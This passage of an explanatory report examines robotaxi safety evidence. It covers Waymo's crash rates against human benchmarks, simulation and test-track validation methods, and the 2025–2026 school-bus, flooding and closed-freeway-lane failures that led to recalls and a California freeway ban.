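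Reimer thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Waymo's cars have about one-twentieth as many serious crashes as human drivers but more than one-sixth as many injury crashes, so they meet a standard of ten times safer for serious crashes but not for injury crashes.

### Other robotaxi companies

Waymo's results can't be generalised to the whole industry, and its competitors publish too little data to be judged in the same way. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. They judged that Cruise's cars were, or may have been, mainly responsible for 22 per cent of their driverless crashes, compared with 16 per cent for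 Waymo's. Those percentages represent only nine crashes for Cruise and ten for Waymo, so the difference could easily be chance.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The claim depends on what Tesla counts as notable, but by the 3/n rule, even a perfect record over that distance would show only that the rate was below about 7.9 per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in Austin, where Tesla launched its service, is 3.25 per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 29 per cent chance of having none.

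Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, was in eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (Webtekno, 2026) adds that the four crashes in driverless service happened at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph). The two crashes with reported injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a driver on board. Without knowing how many miles the Cybercabs drove, we can't tell from these crashes whether they are safer than human drivers.

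The pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026) is more critical, arguing from federal reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its miles. Motorhead notes that remote operators had intervened in five cases, and also finds that Tesla's supervised driver assistance now goes fewer miles between collisions. Part of that decline may come from a shift towards city driving, which rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the system's miles in about a year. City streets have more crashes per mile, so the average can get worse even if the software doesn't.

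### What each argument predicted

People who wanted to prioritise common human errors predicted that self-driving cars would prevent many injuries by avoiding drunk, distracted and illegal driving, even before they could handle every situation. Waymo's record strongly supports this for city streets. Teoh and colleagues' result of 68 per cent is much closer to the industry group's estimate of 72 per cent for cars that obey traffic law than to IIHS's earlier estimate of about a third. The comparison is only rough because both estimates were for roads with no human drivers.

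Injury data from these streets contradict the strongest version of the argument for prioritizing rare events, that a car can't be safer than a human driver while there are still rare situations it can't handle. But the data don't show that work on rare events was unnecessary. Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars handled difficult situations badly, and that at its scale, pedestrians regularly step out from behind parked cars. Its engineers spent years preparing the cars for such events, and nobody has published crash rates for a similar fleet without that preparation. The low crash rate could come from removing common errors, handling rare events well, or both.

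A more moderate version of the argument is that once a car stops making common errors, rare events will cause most of the remaining harm. The crash types are some evidence against this. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear, and in most such crashes in the earlier data, another vehicle hit the Waymo. But crash records omit failures that hurt nobody, such as blocking an ambulance. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to sort the 183 crashes by cause, but companies often redact the necessary descriptions in federal crash reports.

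## Testing with staged and simulated rare events

A new version of the driving software has no crash record. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) write in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo needs to finish its evaluation within several weeks of choosing a version for release. Even if the whole fleet ran the new version for four weeks, it would drive only about 15 million miles. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have a 14 per cent chance of occurring in that distance. If it did, engineers would see how the car handled it only once, at one speed and in one kind of light, and the test would have put people on the street at risk. Companies therefore create rare events on test tracks and in simulation.

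### Staging emergencies on a closed track

Kusano and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, describe tests of emergencies that another road user starts. Staff rehearse each one on a closed track with only one vehicle or person moving at a time. They mark the last point at which the car can brake and a line that nobody else may cross. Then they act out the event, using mannequins if it would be too dangerous for people, while a car records it with its sensors.

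Engineers turn the recording into a simulation and run each new version of the software on it. They can also change the speed or position of the other road users, so that a safe pass on the track becomes a collision unless the car reacts. The software still has to process real sensor data, including its noise. For events that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those at high speed, engineers simulate the sensor data too.

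Waymo chooses events to test from crash databases, videos of near misses and its own driving. Before it expanded from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it compared their streets. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at speed 17 times as often in the new areas. Staff added scenarios in which a person breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The full set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them with pedestrians or cyclists.

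To check the simulator, staff repeat about 70 scenarios on the track, using soft mannequins and the same software. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with the real one or ahead of it, meaning it stops no sooner. The comparison is a good check on timing and braking, but it covers only about 0.5 per cent of the scenarios, all with targets that a car can safely hit.

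### Replaying real events with changes

When a safety driver takes over, engineers can use the car's log to simulate what the software would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a case in which a vehicle crossed the car's path from behind an obstruction. In the simulation, the Waymo slowed by 23 mph and began to swerve, but still collided.

Replay becomes less reliable as the simulated car moves away from its recorded path. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a driver who would have braked in response to the car's new path drives on. The cameras also did not record the view from that path, and software that reconstructs it from the old images produces visible errors.

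Engineers can also add hazards to recordings of real drives. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test published in November, does this to measure whether driving models react. When the object appeared half a second ahead, even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22 per cent of cases in one set of recordings and 28 per cent in another. A crash in those cases is not necessarily the result of bad driving, so testers need a standard for what a good driver could have avoided.

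### A reference driver as the pass mark

Waymo's standard is a model of a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger. The company calls it NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

The hard part is deciding when the model should react. In a laboratory, a researcher can switch on a light and time the response, but danger in traffic often develops gradually. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains a solution that Waymo uses. The clock starts at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected, and the driver responds once enough of that evidence has built up. Researchers fit a straight line to the responses of real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

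response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising evidence until the surprising event is fully apparent. Suppose a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.5. If a child darts out and the danger is plain after 0.2 seconds, the modelled response time is 0.6 seconds. If an oncoming car drifts across the centre line over two seconds, the response time is 1.5 seconds.

Lowering *a* makes the standard stricter, much as choosing a quicker person would. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. It also tests the model with braking only, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

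Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. In each group, the car must do at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and likely serious injuries, so good results with cars can't make up for bad results with cyclists. A collision counts as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated risk of such an injury is at least 1.5 per cent for a child on foot, 10 per cent for an adult on foot, or 5 per cent in a crash between vehicles.

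Scenarios in which the model always avoids a collision, or never can, do little to distinguish good driving from bad, so Waymo concentrates on those in between. Its software met the standard for San Francisco and Phoenix, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the collision counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the software passed easily.

### Reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler

Testers can also avoid relying on engineers' imagination by starting with fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) looked for every fatal crash in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and found 107. The team, all from Waymo, had enough records and a suitable map to simulate 72 of them. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing who wanted the results or why.

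The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software from February 2021. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who started the conflict, for example by running a red light. In 39, it replaced the other driver, who had to respond. The researchers timed the software's approach so that the vehicles would meet if neither reacted. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

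| Type of crash | Waymo replaces the driver who started it: avoided | Waymo replaces the other driver: avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
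| Total | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided all 52 crashes in the first role without hard braking or sharp steering, by stopping at red lights, waiting for gaps and staying in its lane. This supports the argument for removing common human errors, but any car that obeys traffic law would almost certainly have avoided these crashes. The simulations leave out crashes that only software would start, such as one caused by misreading a strange object.

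The second role is a harder test, and the software avoided 32 of those crashes, or 82 per cent. It needed an emergency manoeuvre in only 12 of the 32. In the four that it made less severe, another driver turned left across its path at the last moment. The impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in the best case and from 43 to 35 mph in the worst. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

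These results could be too favourable. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level. Police records rarely described the surrounding traffic, so the simulations mostly lacked the passing vehicles that might have hidden a pedestrian. However, the simulations also assumed that the other driver never braked or swerved, as many real drivers would, which made the tests harder for the software.

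Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested the reference driver in 16 of the same conflicts. These appear to be the 12 that had needed an emergency manoeuvre and the four that the software had only made less severe. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes, and the reference driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the reference driver. The difference of two crashes is small, but even matching a modelled driver who never looks away is a good result.

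The comparison covers only the emergency. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the reference driver enters the conflict doing whatever the car was already doing, at the same speed. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision worked this way.

The same feature can hide changes between versions. One new version of Waymo's software braked early and hard for crossing pedestrians whom the old version had passed closely, which caused more simulated collisions. But its result relative to the reference driver worsened by only one collision, because the reference driver's manoeuvres had also changed. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes.

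### Generated driving worlds

A driving world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record and updates the scene as the car moves. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one used with Alpamayo 1, an earlier relative of two of the models in the German long-tail test. Alpamayo sets the steering and braking, a simulator calculates where everything moves, and OmniDreams generates the next camera images, which go back to Alpamayo. Because the images are generated, the view can stay complete when the car leaves a recorded path. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that can generate a scene from scratch, continue a recorded one or change part of it.

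Waymo announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

Engineers can control the model by changing the car's path, moving other road users and traffic signals, or describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

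The announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated data matches real sensor data. This matters most for the strangest scenes, because there are hardly any lidar recordings of elephants on roads to compare with. A converted dashcam video is more trustworthy because the event happened, although the model still generates the lidar readings. The generated scene must also respond correctly to what the car does. If the images show the car stopping sooner than its brakes would allow, the test will miss collisions.

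### Making danger common, then correcting for it

A car that fails 5 per cent of staged emergencies will not crash on 5 per cent of its trips, because engineers chose those emergencies for being dangerous. Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, so its pass mark gives no crash rate. Importance sampling can produce one. Testers make dangerous behaviour more frequent in simulation, then give each crash less weight to make up for it:

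crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated drives, and cᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive's events in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulation.

Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and that the car crashes in 2 per cent of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is two crashes per million drives. An ordinary simulation would need 50 million drives to produce 100 crashes. If testers make the other driver cut in on half of all drives, they can expect 100 crashes in only 10,000 drives. Each one gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002:

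100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002

This is again two per million, from 5,000 times fewer drives.

The method has two requirements. The simulation must include everything that could cause a crash, because weighting the results cannot account for a hazard that never appears, such as a mattress. Testers must also know how common each event is in real driving. If drivers cut in dangerously on one drive in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low. Testers have less data for estimating the frequency of rarer events.

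### Dense reinforcement learning

Longer drives make importance sampling harder, because each drive's weight is the product of the ratios from every moment of the drive. If the ratio is always 0.9 in one drive and always 1.1 in another, their weights after 100 steps are about 0.00003 and 14,000. A few drives with enormous weights would then determine the result.

Feng, Sun and colleagues published a solution in *Nature* in 2023, in a paper titled *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their method, the surrounding vehicles drive normally almost all the time, so most of the ratios stay close to 1. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of those vehicles makes a dangerous move. The network learns by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards actions with good results. Here, the reward is higher when the estimate of the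 crash rate is more precise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because nearly every moment on the road is uneventful, and the network learns nothing from such moments. The researchers removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones, so they call the training "dense". In a preliminary test that aimed only to cause as many crashes as possible, they discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary one made no progress.

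In the researchers' basic simulation, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in normal traffic and once in 310 drives in the dangerous traffic. After the researchers weighted the dangerous-traffic results to reflect normal conditions, the two crash rates agreed. They needed about 91,000 drives in dangerous traffic to estimate the rate to within 30 per cent, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. The same dangerous traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining.

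Making crashes more frequent in testing does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the real crash rate. Another way of training the network produced more crashes but underestimated that rate, which would have made the car look safer than it was.

The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision that would have taken more than 20 million runs on each with normal traffic. But they varied only the traffic and the road layout, and real sensors did not have to detect the virtual cars. The study was a major advance in testing how a car responds to dangerous drivers, but it did not test whether the car would recognise debris or cope with fog.

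Later researchers have extended the idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a map of risk around the car to give learning software more frequent feedback about danger. Waymo also searches adaptively for new failures, but keeps a fixed set of scenarios for its pass mark. If the scenarios changed with each version, engineers could not tell whether a worse score meant worse driving or a harder test.

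### Which rare scenes are worth testing

A collection of unusual scenes can contain many that don't matter, such as a person with a disco ball who stays on the pavement. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include an unusual object or event only if it makes the car change what it does, for example by braking or changing lane. They used an AI model to search recordings from the self-driving company Motional and score each clip for difficulty. Human experts then checked the harder clips and accepted 82 per cent. The final collection has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from several US cities.

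This rule is sensible because it selects scenes by their effect on driving. But the recordings show only what the car did, so the rule could leave out a hazard that the car should have reacted to but didn't.

The researchers scored planned paths from 0 to 100, with heavy penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Their own model scored 65.0 when they trained it only on the recorded routes, and 73.1 when the training also included explanations of the scene, the right decision and the risks of the alternatives. It scored only 52.6 when they trained it instead on NAVSIM, a collection of more ordinary driving. Training on the rare scenes did not transfer fully to NAVSIM's own test either, where that model scored 72.7, compared with 82.0 for the one trained on NAVSIM. Differences in cameras and other equipment may explain part of both gaps.

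As in the German test, other road users did not react to the planned paths. This leaves out recovery from a first mistake, one of the hardest parts of an unusual event.

In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the simulated car's actions affect what happens next. They started with dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities. For each video, software worked out the car's position by matching the scene to Google Street View images, then reconstructed the road, the traffic and objects such as cones and barriers. This produced 4,244 scenes.

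To find faulty reconstructions, the researchers replayed the original driver's route through each scene. The drivers had all got through without incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. They kept the 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100, then tested five planners on them:

| Planner | Method | Score out of 100 | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto, with safety rules | Learned and hand-written | 57.5 | 4.7% |
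| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |

All five often failed to make the lane changes the roadworks required. PlanTF had few collisions but made little progress. The planners that used hand-written rules did much better than the purely learned ones, which is some evidence for Koopman's and Shladover's view that learned software needs explicit safety rules alongside it.

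The scoring was strict because it counted only the lanes on the human driver's route as open. When the researchers allowed every mapped lane, the best score rose to 68.8. The planners failed even though they were given the position of every object and didn't have to detect the cones. They are research systems trained on ordinary driving, and their scores don't show how a robotaxi would perform, although robotaxis have also driven into closed work zones.

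### Hazards that nobody thought to test

Engineers can stage only the events they think of, and simulated sensors may detect things that real ones would miss. Waymo's data show the first problem. Its staff reviewed 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have crashed while responding to another road user. In 106 of them (25 per cent), Waymo's existing scenarios did not cover the event. Like a Good–Turing estimate, this suggests that roughly one in four similar events would have been new to the test set. Many of the gaps were fairly mundane, with 46 of the 106 involving vehicles that left parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

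Waymo added scenarios for all 106, which is the best reply to the criticism. Road logs, crash records and dashcam videos contain events that no engineer had to imagine. An automated search can also find dangerous combinations of familiar behaviour. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, three vehicles boxed in the self-driving car and caused a crash. Importance sampling would give such a crash little weight if real drivers almost never behave that way.

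A company may not have to prepare for every imaginable situation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) discusses a proposed UN rule that a system must not cause collisions that are both foreseeable and preventable. The paper uses traffic data to decide which situations a developer should foresee, and a simulated skilled driver to decide which collisions were preventable. This is a workable legal standard, but it does not remove the risk of deaths from unforeseen hazards.

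The criticism of simulated sensors is harder to answer. Kusano and colleagues found that results depend heavily on realistic sensor data, and they recommend checking simulated data carefully before relying on it. Waymo tests its perception software separately and reran the whole San Francisco set with simulated light fog. These checks are most convincing when engineers have real recordings for comparison, which they often lack for the rarest events.

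ISO 21448, an international safety standard, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation, as in Tempe. Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system handles them safely. They reduce known hazards by testing and fixing them. They search for unknown ones with road tests and varied simulations, and add whatever they find to the known set.

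A self-driving car that has never encountered a mattress on the road might drive into one. This hazard is unknown until a test driver has to brake for a mattress or the car hits one in a simulation. Once it is known, engineers can fix the software and keep the scene as a permanent test. Waymo runs new software on large amounts of old driving data partly to find such failures.

Developers can't count the hazards they haven't found, so they have to estimate how many remain from how often new ones still appear in similar conditions. The search also depends on noticing each failure. If the car passes close to an object that its sensors missed and nothing happens, the log may contain no sign of the hazard.

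## Remote help, recalls and road bans after failures in unusual situations

A car in service will sometimes meet a hazard that its developers never found, so it needs a fallback, a safe action to take when its software is unsure. The car can slow down, stop, pull over or ask a person for help. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars failed near school buses, on flooded roads and in closed freeway lanes. The right fix for such a failure depends on whether the car failed to detect the hazard, misjudged what to do about it, or had a fallback that did not work.

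### What a car can do when it is unsure

Slowing down is usually the easiest response, and it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors time to collect more readings. But a car going 25 mph on a freeway endangers the traffic behind it, and it still has to either continue or stop.

Stopping works well on a quiet street but can be dangerous in a fast lane. A driver who comes up behind a stationary car at 65 mph, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop. Looking at a phone for two seconds first adds another 58 metres. A stopped car can also block an ambulance.

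Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it requires a free place to stop. A car in the fast lane of a freeway may have to cross several lanes to reach the shoulder, which roadworks may have closed. On some city streets, parked cars line both kerbs without a gap.

The car can also contact remote assistance. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines this as information or advice that a person at another location gives to a driverless vehicle. The person does not steer. A Level 4 car must still be able to stop safely by itself, because the advice may be late or wrong.

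Remote staff are most likely to answer late when many cars need help at once. Suppose 4,000 cars each send one question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. About 17 staff would be busy at any moment, so a company might have 25 on duty. If a power cut then puts out the traffic lights and 500 cars send a question within a minute, the last car would wait about ten minutes, even if all 25 staff did nothing else. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's cars have stopped at intersections during a real power cut.

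### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when children are getting on or off and its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

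Waymo explained the fault in the recall report it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

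The cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, so the failure was in the software's decision-making. Two sensible rules conflicted, and the software gave precedence to the wrong one. The existing rule about priority vehicles had caused no known trouble until engineers changed a different part of the system.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions that resulted from the fault.

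The Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would, but Waymo refused to suspend service. Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) noted that the district had now documented 19 illegal passes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

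At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six. Nobody was hurt.

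Here, the car's first response was correct and its fallback failed. The agent gave the wrong answer, but the design also let one answer outweigh what the car's own sensors had recorded. Suppose that the software was 95 per cent sure that the signals were on, and that agents get such questions wrong once in 100 times. After a "No", the probability that the signals were on would still be

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

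A one-in-six chance that children are boarding is a good reason to keep waiting or to ask a second person. The NTSB has not published the software's actual confidence level.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing that fix. The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If that is true, later changes may have worked, although schools were closed for part of that time.

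Waymo said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives a rough estimate that their record was perhaps ten times worse, but he does not set out the calculation. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and a consistent way of catching violations. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car.

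Koopman also asked whether the fault was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had missed it or failed to fix it. If it was new, the millions of miles that earlier software had driven safely were a poor guide to how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's recall report indicates that the first fault was new. This is good evidence for Reimer's warning about relying on old miles, at least for one kind of situation, but it does not explain the violations after the fix.

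### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles and every version of the driverless software since March 2022.

The software again detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Slowing is the right response to a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. The report limits the defect to higher-speed roads and gives no reason. The software may have treated stopping as more dangerous there because of traffic behind, which is often true, but not when the road ahead is impassable.

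Depth is hard to measure because cameras and lidar mostly sense the surface of the water. A stored map could help. If it shows that the road dips 60 centimetres below the water's edge, the water is about 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point, because its surface is level. This estimate fails if the flood has washed away the road.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain without waiting for new software. It changed its maps and tightened its weather limits to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA wrote to the company on 11 May (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

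### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Within a year, its cars had driven into closed lanes or roadworks at least 24 times. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes a later filing, 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
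|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again; updated software from 16 June; began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight events in closed lanes | Updated software on 6 November |
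| 9 November | Three cars entered coned-off lanes | Later paused freeway service nationwide |

The failures were of different kinds. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which is a failure of detection. In May, Waymo attributed the events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Giving too much priority to other hazards is a failure of judgement. It could happen in a planner that scores paths by expected harm if the penalty for crossing a line of cones is too small. A gap between two cones would then score well as a way around slow traffic, even though it leads to workers.

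The fallback also failed, because the cars kept driving at speed after entering construction zones. A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not slow down for it or request help. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a trip in May in which a Waymo carrying a couple accelerated through a construction zone while police chased it.

Waymo's June remedy addressed each of these steps. It helped the software recognize construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones, tracked planned closures better, and gave remote staff more ability to help. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

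That remedy was not enough. On 9 November, three days after another update, the three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 met a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold everyone back. It tried to get past the officers and went briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Traffic breaks are uncommon, and the right response depends on understanding why the police car is moving oddly. A planner that treats it as just another slow vehicle would likely try to overtake it.

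California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway service in all its other markets, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

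On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers reports cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no final remedy at the end of November. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars for the intersection problem on 6 November.

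The software seems to have treated an instruction as over once it lost sight of the person giving it. A human driver told to wait by an officer keeps waiting when a lorry passes between them. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded its record of a pedestrian's past movement each time it reclassified her.

Waymo points out that the closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if one in five such incursions led to a collision, there would be a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in the 11 events from October and November (0.8¹¹). The events were also fairly frequent. Waymo's fleet drives about 22 million miles in 40 days, so 11 events in that time is one every 2 million miles on all roads, and the rate per freeway mile is higher.

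### Restricting where and when the cars drive

Waymo responded to the flooding and freeway failures by narrowing its cars' operational design domain before it had a complete software fix. Unlike retraining a network, this works at once and has an effect that engineers can predict. For example, a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane.

Keeping cars off certain roads does not change how they respond to a hazard, so it protects people only if the company can predict where the hazard will be. Weather limits keep cars away from roads that flood in storms, but they do not help when a water main bursts in dry weather. Similarly, a list of planned closures does not include lanes that police close after a crash.

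Limiting where the cars drive may also leave part of the problem on the streets they still use. City streets have roadworks and police directing traffic too, and Waymo still drives there. School buses are even harder to exclude, because they stop on ordinary streets throughout a city. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road at school times, as Austin asked. Koopman suggests narrower measures, either putting safety drivers in the cars or using existing bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from buses.

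Restrictions can make travel less safe as well as less convenient. Passengers who can't get a robotaxi may drive themselves. Freeway trips may move to city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile. A fleet that avoids roadworks also collects fewer recordings of them, although test cars with specialists on board make up for some of this.

### Everyday situations with unusual rules

School buses run every school day and roadworks are part of ordinary driving, so these failures do not fit the argument for putting rare events first very well. Engineers can learn about school buses' stop arms without a billion miles of driving. The software also made new kinds of mistakes, unlike common human errors such as speeding or drunk driving.

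Each side can still find some support in these cases. Koopman argues that a system that learns from examples will tend to struggle with comparatively rare situations that have their own rules. A driver can go after stopping at a stop sign on a post, but has to wait for the one on a school bus to fold away. There are far more recordings of stop signs on posts than on buses. The traffic break and the hidden officer are closer to true edge cases.

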